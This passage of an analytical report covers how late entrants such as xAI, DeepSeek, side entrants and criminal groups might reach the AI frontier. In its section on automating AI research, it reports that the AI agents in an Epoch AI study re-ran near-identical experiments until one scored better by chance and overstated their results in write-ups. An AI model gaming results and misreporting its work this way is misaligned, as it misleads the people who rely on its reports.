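Elon Musk's xAI is the best test of whether a late entrant can catch up with the leaders by spending heavily, because money hardly constrained it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk founds xAI, about when GPT-4 comes out |
| November 2023 | First Grok chatbot |
| Mid-2024 | Colossus opens in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, after what xAI says were 122 days of building |
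| February 2025 | Grok 3: 3.5 × 10^26 operations, ECI 139 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 operations, ECI 147 |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| 2026 | Colossus 2 is the largest known data centre, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s |

xAI built Colossus so quickly partly because it used an existing factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. The first stage was far smaller than a gigawatt, so 122 days doesn't contradict the usual estimate of about two years for a site of that size. It does show that an entrant can cut the wait if it accepts a smaller start, higher costs and trouble with the neighbours.

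xAI reached the frontier with Grok 4, 28 months after the company was founded. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, a tie given the margin of error. Four weeks later, GPT-5 passed Grok 4 with a score of 150, though it took far less compute to train. Grok 3 had looked even less efficient, scoring about the same as DeepSeek's R1 with nearly 90 times the compute. That comparison is unfair to Grok 3, however, because the version Epoch tested did not reason step by step.

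The company has since fallen behind. In October 2026, its Grok 4.7 came last among models from five developers on a test of office and coding work, scoring 55 percent against 69 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Grok 4.7 tied for first on a test of repairing security flaws. SpaceXAI now rents much of its capacity to competitors.

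By moving quickly, xAI joined the leading developers and held the lead for four weeks at most. Few entrants could achieve even that, because they would need billions of dollars before they had any sales, an owner willing to take large risks, and chips available for immediate delivery. Such chips are harder to get now that the leaders reserve capacity more than a year ahead.

### Can AI do the catching up?

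If AI can do research, a late entrant might not need hundreds of experienced staff. Mirendil (2026), a new AI lab that raised $1 billion in November, announced that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a coding model from scratch in 3.5 months with less than $10 million of compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the number used to train GPT-4.

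*硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that agents did over 99 percent of the programming, experiments and troubleshooting when the startup Mirendil pretrained a model. They started from general open-source software and public data, without distillation. At predicting code from seven projects it had not seen in training, the model came second to Kimi K3 and beat the base models of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3.

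This is impressive evidence that a small team can now do the engineering. But Mirendil-Base is a specialised model, and predicting code is a much narrower skill than completing a programming job. The human contribution also mattered more than 1 percent suggests. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) notes that the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Mirendil's founders had worked at DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, so the company started with judgement that most newcomers lack.

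Agents do much worse when they have to supply that judgement themselves. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better training method, giving each 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither AI had seen, which lets a model learn from its own mistakes.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, or 15 percent after adjusting for slower training. It seems to have done so by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

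The follow-up tests matter more for a late entrant, which mostly needs to reproduce known ideas. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short of the original result. So did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. One test of one method can't establish a general limit, and Owen and Bye expect rapid progress.

In another experiment, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to check but struggle on other tasks, which fits all these cases.

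### Is late entry getting harder?

Recursive self-improvement is the strongest reason to expect late entry to get harder, because the leaders have better AI models to do research and more chips to run them on. So far the evidence for it is weak. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was starting on recursive self-improvement, but Google DeepMind's own report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall speed-up in its research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

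DeepMind also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the speedup were real, rivals that stayed at the old rate would fall about three and a half months further behind each year. DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually high score to more money and compute, but by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

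Compute is a more certain obstacle. American companies are building data centres much faster than anyone else, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Restricted releases also make it harder to catch up, because followers can't study the restricted models or train their own on the outputs.

The price of any fixed level of AI capability keeps falling, the best open models keep improving, and AI agents can do engineering that used to require a large team. These changes make it easier for a late entrant to follow the leaders, but they help much less with taking the lead, because the leaders benefit from them too.

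To catch up, a follower has to improve faster than the leaders for a long time. If it starts seven months behind and improves 30 percent faster, it needs 7/0.3, or about 23 months. Actual differences are smaller, or the leader is improving faster. scaling01 estimates that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year on the ECI and OpenAI 14.3. At those rates, Z.ai would take about four years to close a gap of 8 points, the average between open and closed models in early 2026. Anthropic was gaining 18 to 25 points a year, depending on whether Mythos Preview is counted, so Z.ai was falling further behind Anthropic.

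An actor that starts from nothing may not have time to catch up. Even xAI took 28 months to reach the frontier. In October 2026, the consultancy Gladstone AI surveyed staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months. The results from DeepMind and Epoch AI suggest that this is too soon, but a newcomer would still arrive late even if the forecast were off by a year.

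## Finding entrants that come from other fields

xAI took 28 months to reach the frontier, even though money hardly constrained it. A side entrant can save part of that time because it already owns something that a new company would have to assemble.

### Assets that convert quickly

Of the assets an entrant from another field may already have, chips are the fastest to convert to AI work. A cluster used to predict share prices can start training a language model within weeks, and the engineers who run it need little retraining. A site with a grid connection saves much of the two years it takes to build a gigawatt data centre, but its owner still has to buy servers. Private data mostly help with narrow tasks, since a general model learns largely from text that anyone can collect. Cash takes the longest to put to use because the entrant has to exchange it for all the other assets.

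An entrant that converts an asset to AI development gives up whatever the asset was earning. An idle computing cluster earns almost nothing, but one that serves paying customers can earn more than the model trained on it would be worth.

How much compute an entrant needs depends on how close to the frontier it wants to be. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. If final training runs take 10 to 23 percent of research compute, a developer needs 1,100 to 2,600 H100-equivalents for a year to work at V3's scale, and 17,000 to 40,000 to work at the scale of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2.

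### How a hedge fund built DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng and two university classmates began trading during the global financial crisis, and in 2015 they founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to select its trades. By 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion).

High-Flyer's stock of AI chips grew from about 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019. In 2021, a year before the American export controls began, the company spent a billion yuan on Firefly II, a cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The cluster equalled about 3,200 H100s by rated speed, so High-Flyer already had enough computing power to develop a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3.

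Liang said in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) that pure quantitative investing would take only a few of these chips, and that he had bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared them to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and likes to play.

High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023 and announced it would pursue AGI. Liang expected little help from venture capitalists, who wanted products and a way to cash out, so High-Flyer paid for the work from its research budget. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* cites a report that High-Flyer's initial investment may have been 3 billion yuan (about $410 million). That is over 70 times the $5.6 million DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3.

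High-Flyer also lent staff to DeepSeek. The fund mostly hired new graduates and people one or two years out of university for its core technical jobs, and Liang argued that experienced people repeat what they already know. Researchers at the Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that over half had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek therefore didn't depend on hiring from American laboratories, which is how most neolabs get their founders. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that some of DeepSeek's efficient methods came from High-Flyer's long practice at getting more out of its chips.

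The result surprised investors. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after the release of DeepSeek's R1, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

The number of chips DeepSeek had by then is disputed. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said it had 50,000 H100s, but ThePrint notes that he gave no evidence. According to leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips and that DeepSeek could also "acquire some noncompliant chips".

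DeepSeek has since outgrown the hedge fund, even though High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6 percent in 2025. In June 2026 it raised outside money for the first time, taking in more than 50 billion yuan. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that investors got no votes and can't sell for five years, except for a state-backed AI fund, which kept its voting rights. A second round that autumn raised roughly 100 billion yuan and valued the company at $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Liang still owns 67.4 percent of the company.

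DeepSeek is now a well-funded follower that competes mainly on price. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) reports that an average task on a standard set of tests cost 2 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model in July 2026 and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5. Distillation, which Americans have accused DeepSeek of, may explain part of its later progress, but it doesn't explain how the company could afford to start.

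### The warnings that analysts missed

Senior American officials said DeepSeek had surprised them, although much of the evidence was public. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* points out that in 2023 Chinese media had described DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI and its large Beijing office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's models, and a Bloomberg columnist praised one in mid-2024. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch" before R1's full release.

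DeepSeek was hard to tell apart from thousands of other ambitious companies. The Jamestown Foundation suggests several signs analysts could have used, including High-Flyer Technology's official status as a "high-tech enterprise". But 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province alone received that status in 2023. The Cipher Brief suggests watching companies from Hangzhou because the city subsidises computing, but that would also leave a very long list of companies.

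Counting chips would have worked far better. In May 2023 于 cited a report that no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 of the chips used for AI. Apart from one hedge fund, the companies 于 had in mind were large technology companies such as Baidu, so the fund should have stood out.

People who knew about the chips still misunderstood why Liang was buying them. Fortune (2025) reports that his acquaintances saw the purchases as a quirky hobby, and others assumed that High-Flyer wanted the chips for predicting prices. An analyst could have checked the second explanation by asking how many chips a fund of that size needs.

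### Phones, food delivery, banks and universities

DeepSeek is the most famous side entrant, but companies and institutions in several other fields have also trained large models.

| Entrant | What it converted | Result | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (phones and cars) | Cash, engineers and devices to put models in | MiMo models, from April 2025 | Follower with the best open-weight model in October |
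| Meituan (food delivery) | Cash, chips and engineers | LongCat-Flash, 560 billion parameters, September 2025 | Follower |
| Nvidia (chips) | Its own chips and software engineers | Nemotron open-weight models | Follower and main supplier |
| Sberbank (Russian bank) | Cash and computing centres | GigaChat, about 700 billion parameters in its largest 2025 version | Distant follower |
| SK Telecom (South Korean telecoms) | Data centres, customers and engineers | A.X K1, 519 billion parameters, December 2025 | Follower in a state-backed programme |
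| Ai2 (Seattle nonprofit) | Donations, grants and researchers | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters, November 2025 | Follower among smaller open models |
| MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi university) | State funding, researchers and local partners' chips | K2 Think, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, September 2025 | Follower |

Xiaomi has come closest to the frontier, though its best model was well short of the top five in October 2026. By then it had hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on models at DeepSeek, another entrant that came from a different field. Xiaomi can use a cheap model of its own in every phone and car it sells.

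Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens with an average of about 27 billion active parameters. That took roughly 3.2 × 10^24 operations, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, so by 2025 Meituan could afford a training run of a size that had seemed remarkable nine months earlier. It also has a defensive motive, because an AI assistant that orders food could replace its app.

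Nvidia has better access to chips than any other company, but it loses a sale on each chip it keeps. Free models that run well on Nvidia chips encourage other companies to buy more chips, so Nvidia gains even if its Nemotron models never earn anything. But a Nemotron model good enough to take business from OpenAI would hurt one of Nvidia's best customers, which gives Nvidia a reason not to build a frontier model.

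Sberbank and SK Telecom build models partly so that their countries don't depend on foreign ones. These models can do well at home even if they aren't close to the best models elsewhere.

Nonprofits and universities have skilled researchers but depend on others for computing power. Marin, a project that began at Stanford in 2024, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in September 2026 on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the model has 23 billion active parameters and will train on 18 trillion tokens, with a planned finish on 1 December. The run needs about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $3.5 million at $2 per H100-hour. One donor can therefore fund a run nearly as large as DeepSeek-V3's, but Grok 4 took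 200 times as much computation as Marin's run.

Such projects also lose people to richer employers. Ali Farhadi, who became Ai2's chief executive in 2023, left in 2026 to join Microsoft's Superintelligence team. These projects may do better in narrow fields. Open Athena reports that a DNA model built on Marin's platform was competitive with a model 40 times its size and took about 2,000 times less computation to train.

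### Training over the internet

A project could combine many small contributions of computing power over the internet instead of asking for one large donation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large company training a model across several of its own data centres, which needs no volunteers.

The main obstacle is slow connections, because in ordinary training chips exchange updates at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model of V3's size would take 5,000 years to train this way over typical home connections.

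Developers have two main ways around this. In the first, each participant holds a complete copy of the model, trains it alone for many steps and then shares only the change. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges. They divided most of the change into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 4,096 × 32 bits to 64 × 14 bits, a 146-fold reduction. Participants saved what they left out and added most of it to the next round. A checking program tested whether contributions improved the model and rejected bad ones.

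Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which rent for about $50 an hour.

The second way is to give each participant only a few layers of the model and pass compressed intermediate results between them, which lets people with ordinary graphics cards take part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training Pluralis-8B this way for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them consumer hardware. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster.

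Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives a rough count of the operations in each run:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these by computation, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published in June, reports no larger model trained on this kind of network. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers stopped training after two days and used about 1/700 as much computation. 0G Labs (2026) also claims the record, for a 107-billion-parameter model it trained with China Mobile in 2025. Parameter counts are a poor basis for such claims because they don't reflect how long training lasted.

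Covenant-72B, the product of the largest training run conducted over the internet, scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released nearly three years earlier in 2023, scored 65.6 percent. Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as training Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI found that training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. At those rates, a 1,000-fold gap between them would close in about five years. But internet runs started as tiny experiments, and sustaining their growth would require far more participants. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Equipment worth as much as the Bitcoin network's, about $30 billion, could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. From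 these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Adding participants also reduces efficiency. Going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single data centre.

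The organisations can be fragile too. In April 2026, Covenant's team left Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that had coordinated its training run. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that the team accused a Bittensor co-founder of having far more control than the network's image suggested, though nobody had independently confirmed this. Training over the internet can produce entrants far behind the leaders, and it may matter mainly because regulators who watch only large data centres would miss it.

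### Looking for the next side entrant

A search for the next DeepSeek can take two steps:

1. List everyone who holds enough convertible assets for the level in question, starting with chips and power.
2. Ask who would gain from converting them, counting curiosity, prestige and fear of dependence as well as profit. Holding far more chips than the main business needs is the best sign.

The second step has to include motives other than money. Liang said in 2023 that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for his research, so a search limited to people seeking profit would have missed him.

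China's other quantitative funds are obvious candidates. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) counts 91 that managed more than 5 billion yuan in November 2025. A 5-billion-yuan fund that charged 1 percent of assets and 20 percent of gains would earn about $50 million a year in fees at the industry's average return of 30.5 percent. That could pay for research on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, which is now nearly two years old. Research on the scale of MAI-Base-2 would cost at least $300 million a year at $2 per H100-hour, so a fund would need to manage about 30 billion yuan and spend all its fees on the research.

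That leaves only the largest funds, and most of those probably want their chips for trading. A fund that manages clients' money also has less freedom than High-Flyer, which had stopped taking outside money. Ubiquant, another large Chinese fund, released open-weight coding models in January 2026, so the search does find real entrants, though they are likely to be specialised followers.

Bitcoin miners also pass the first step, because of their electricity supply rather than their machines. The figures behind Epoch AI's $30 billion estimate imply that about $19 billion of it is for chips that can only mine. They also imply that the network draws around 14 gigawatts, enough for 14 very large AI sites. Filling those sites at $38 billion per gigawatt would cost over $500 billion, which miners don't have.

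Miners gain more by renting out their sites than by training models. IREN, the mining company whose costs Epoch AI used, agreed in November 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing for $9.7 billion over five years. Miners are therefore likely to be suppliers, and an analyst who looked only at their electrical power would mistake them for entrants.

Companies that need huge clusters for self-driving cars or recommendation systems would cause similar false alarms. The search would also miss entrants that own almost nothing, such as Marin before its donation. An analyst would have to track gifts and rental contracts as well as ownership to find them.

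## Judging what criminal and terrorist groups could build themselves

Like a side entrant, a criminal organisation may have earned a lot of money in another business. But it has to hide that money, and it can't advertise for researchers or sign a power contract in its own name.

### What illegal groups earn

A model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 takes about $6 million to $18 million of compute if its developer follows a known recipe. Running a company behind the frontier, such as MiniMax or Z.ai, costs roughly $300 million to $400 million a year. OpenAI, which is at the frontier, expected to spend $50 billion on compute alone in 2026.

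Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' computers and demand payment, took about $820 million in 2025, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Europol, the EU's police agency, thinks the Black Axe network makes billions of euros a year, as quoted in ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*. The other estimates below come from King's College London (Islamic State), RAND (drugs) and the US Institute of Peace (fraud compounds).

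| Source of income | Estimate per year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| All ransomware groups, 2025 | $0.8 billion | Ransoms paid in cryptocurrency |
| Islamic State, 2014 | $1–1.9 billion | Mainly taxes, confiscations and oil |
| Black Axe | Billions of euros | Proceeds of many small operations |
| Mexican drug exporters, about 2010 | $6–7 billion | Gross sales to the United States |
| Fraud compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, 2023 | $44 billion | Money taken from victims |

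Most of these figures are a poor guide to what one organisation could spend. The whole ransomware industry takes in enough to pay for about two companies like Z.ai, but many gangs share that money. American prosecutors say that LockBit, one of the largest gangs, extorted about $500 million in four and a half years. They say its alleged leader received $100 million and the hackers who carried out the attacks kept most of the rest. His share was about $22 million a year, enough for one model like V3 but far too little to run a follower.

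Ransomware income is also unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that 29 percent of victims paid in 2025, down from 63 percent a year earlier.

Money-laundering totals can mislead even more. Criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). But launderers keep only a fee, and the same criminal income may already appear in estimates of fraud or theft. On the other hand, Marrinan (2026) points out in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that the firms that trace these payments report only what they can prove, so the true totals are probably much higher.

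The richest single organisation may be the one allegedly run by Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025, American prosecutors accused him of running fraud compounds with forced labour and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin from him, nearly twice what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

A few criminal organisations could therefore afford to be followers, but none could afford to lead, because all the fraud compounds in three countries together took in less money in a year than OpenAI planned to spend on compute.

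### Chips, power and people

Research at V3's scale needs the equivalent of 1,100 to 2,600 H100s for a year. They would draw only about 2 to 4 megawatts, so electricity isn't much of an obstacle. Chips are harder to get, but smugglers have moved far larger numbers into China. A frontier project would need hundreds of thousands of chips, at sites that would be hard to hide from grid operators, suppliers and satellites.

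An illegal group can also lose its resources suddenly. A cloud company can close its account, and a government can seize its money, as the United States did with Chen's bitcoin. Prosecutors say his organisation laundered money through bitcoin mines. Those sites would have had plenty of power, but mining chips can't train a language model.

Finding staff is the largest obstacle. A gang could match leading companies' salaries, but it couldn't offer valuable shares or a job to put on a CV, and each person it hired could become an informer. Gangs force people in fraud compounds to send messages to victims. Forcing people to do research would work less well, because a guard can't tell whether a researcher whose experiment failed was really trying.

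Mirendil's coding model weakens this argument. One researcher could train it with the help of AI agents, so a small group could build a specialised model if it has someone with that researcher's judgement.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to develop biological and chemical weapons, is the best historical test of what a rich group with its own scientists could build. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the weapons programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with the help of senior insiders, some of them on death row.

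Aum Shinrikyo grew quickly. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It had many more members in Russia. Most of the officials and experts cited in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) estimated its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000.

Japanese police estimated that the cult's wealth grew from 430 million yen in 1989 to 100 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion, in 1995, according to Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow*. Members gave it everything they owned, and it ran businesses that included computer service centres. Adjusted for inflation, its 1995 wealth would keep a company like Z.ai going for five or six years, although Aum couldn't have turned all of it into cash.

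Aum also had educated leaders. Danzig and colleagues profile the six people at the centre of its scientific work, including a physics graduate who had worked at Kobe Steel, a telecommunications engineer who had briefly worked for Japan's space agency, a doctor, a chemist with a master's degree and a virus researcher from Kyoto University.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological and chemical weapons, with interruptions, from 1990 to 1995. The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. The chemical programme killed people, but far fewer than the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted. About 100 members helped build and run a chemical weapons plant, but it never achieved mass production.

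Danzig and colleagues find that the cult had plenty of money and little trouble getting information or materials. Its problems came mostly from how it was organised.

Secrecy limited the work to people Aum's leaders already trusted. They picked whichever loyal member seemed closest to the job, whereas a company would have looked for the best specialist. They put a virus researcher in charge of work on bacteria, though he had little practical experience handling them. Fear of discovery also led the group to make things it could have bought, which caused delays and failures.

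Rank mattered more than skill. The virus researcher owed his position largely to his religious standing and fundraising, and he kept his programme despite repeated failures. The chemist had little authority, and when he objected to a method that less qualified colleagues preferred, his superiors reprimanded him and used it anyway. Asahara's demands for quick results also caused accidents.

Nobody could properly judge the failures either. The virus researcher blamed the equipment, others blamed what he had produced, and secrecy made it hard to get a second opinion.

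Aum also spread its effort across many projects. Bleek describes plans for plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and a trip to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines.

Aum had these problems even though the police mostly left it alone. According to an account quoted in Lawfare, no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Still, fear of searches led Aum to disguise and dismantle some of its equipment, and the threat of a raid in 1995 pushed it into the subway attack before it was fully prepared. A group under serious investigation would presumably have achieved less. But Danzig and colleagues also stress Aum's persistence and warn against taking comfort from failures that came before a deadly success.

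### What carries over to AI

Some of Aum's difficulties would be smaller in AI. Growing living organisms takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a paper, whereas AI developers can download working code and tested training recipes. A failed training run carries no risk of poisoning, and developers can test within hours whether a change has helped. Training a model is also legal, so a group would have to hide its purpose but not necessarily the work. Some ordinary Aum members probably worked in the weapons facilities without knowing what the facilities were for, and engineers at an apparently normal company could be just as unaware of its purpose.

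The organisational problems would remain. In any field, a leader who rewards loyalty can pick the wrong researchers and ignore bad results. AI projects also run into trouble when they move from a small experiment to a large run. Llama 4 disappointed even though Meta had plenty of chips, could hire legally and had no need for secrecy.

AI agents might help a criminal or terrorist group more than money would, since they can do engineering work without being recruited or trusted with the group's aims. But agents that run on a company's servers leave records there. Agents also still do badly when they have to choose the research direction, which was one of Aum Shinrikyo's weaknesses too.

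Aum shows that $1 billion and several science degrees don't guarantee a successful research programme. But it is only one case, and a very strange one, so we can't infer from it how a disciplined criminal business would do.

### Engineering that criminals do buy

Criminal businesses have built technology when it solved an immediate problem. The Zetas cartel built a private radio network across several Mexican states so its members could talk without using telephone companies. In 2011 the Mexican military seized 167 antennas and more than 1,400 radios. The cartel used a specialist to build the network, and Mexican journalists have reported that gangs also kidnapped engineers.

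Other criminals bought their communications from companies that catered to them. EncroChat sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 users, many of them criminals, at around €1,500 for six months. If everyone paid full price, the company would have taken in €180 million a year. Criminal demand can therefore support a technology company with larger sales than MiniMax or Z.ai had in 2025.

These services used existing phones, radios and software, and a small team could run them. They also paid for themselves quickly, because a smuggler who avoids a wiretap saves money the same week. A follower's model might take a year of spending to become useful.

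The companies also failed to protect their customers from the police. French and Dutch police read EncroChat messages for months in 2020, and the FBI secretly ran a rival service, ANOM, that supplied about 12,000 devices. A single supplier for many criminals is an attractive target for the police, and a criminal AI laboratory would be an attractive target too.

### What these groups do with AI now

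The threat reports of 2025 and 2026 mostly describe criminals using other people's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found groups adding AI to their existing methods. One was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups often combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models for different stages of the same operation.

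Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

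Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a shift from early experiments with AI to use on an industrial scale. Google also found an attacker with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and believes AI helped to develop the tool. By September, CyberScoop had summarised Anthropic's latest findings as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) names AI as a driver of cybercrime, alongside encryption and proxies that disguise where internet traffic comes from.

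Even AI products marketed to criminals have tended to be adaptations of existing models. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, reportedly ran on an open-weight model from 2021. The security company Cato Networks found in 2025 that newer versions used xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. Microsoft took legal action that year against a network that resold stolen access to its AI services. Terrorists have mainly used AI for propaganda, such as the videos with AI-generated newsreaders that Islamic State supporters circulated in 2024.

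Anthropic's September 2026 report covers people who used Claude to build their own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names Moonshot and DeepSeek as offenders, but both are AI companies rather than criminal or terrorist groups.

No criminal or terrorist group is publicly known to have trained a large general model from scratch. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AI companies see only what happens on their own services and report only what they detect. They would not see a gang training its own model or running an open-weight model on its own computers. Their reports are good evidence of what criminals find useful, but much weaker evidence of what criminals have never tried. Police seizures and unusual purchases of chips would be better places to look for this activity.

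### Who would want AGI

Most criminals have little reason to build a model. If a fraud network with an income of €2 billion a year spent €350 million on becoming a follower, it would have to raise its income by more than 17 percent to break even. It could get much of the same benefit from an open-weight model at almost no cost. To justify the expense, its own model would have to be better than the best free models, which are only four to ten months behind the frontier. Even Reflection, which has legal access to chips and billions of dollars in funding, hasn't matched those free models.

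A criminal organisation might still pay for a small specialised model that could do something commercial services refuse to do and open models do badly. Like the Zetas' radio network, it would have a definite use and a modest price.

Terrorist groups with political aims usually want territory, recruits or concessions, and AGI is a slow and expensive way to get them. But an apocalyptic group that believes it should bring about the end of the world might want AGI because AGI could be catastrophic. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, first taught that his followers could prevent the end of the world, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

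The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a disaster a value of zero, so every team has some reason to be careful. A team that wanted a disaster would take no precautions. If it raced one rival that kept half of its safety measures, and both teams' skill were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the team that wanted a disaster would win seven times out of eight. This calculation assumes that the two teams are equally capable on average. No known terrorist group comes close to meeting that assumption, because such groups lack the skill, chips and staff, so the motive alone would not decide the race.

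### The level at which such groups take part

No criminal or terrorist group could plausibly lead a race for advanced AI. None could afford it, and none could hide the staff and data centres for long.

A few of the richest criminal organisations could pay for a follower, but they would have trouble staffing it and little reason to try. Smaller groups could train specialised models, and falling prices and better AI agents will make that easier. An apocalyptic group with Aum's wealth is the most worrying candidate, because it wouldn't need the project to make money.

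Protection by a state would change this assessment. Danzig and colleagues make the same exception for weapons programmes, since governments have more people and can bring in outside experts. North Korea is a state that also steals on a large scale. Its hackers took about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 59 percent of the more than $3.4 billion stolen that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). That would fund a follower for five years or more, but North Korea belongs with the states because it can assign scientists to a project and doesn't have to hide from its own police.

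For nearly all other groups outside the law, the realistic level is holder. Some of them are there already, thanks to open-weight models.

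## Judging how criminal and terrorist groups could obtain others' research

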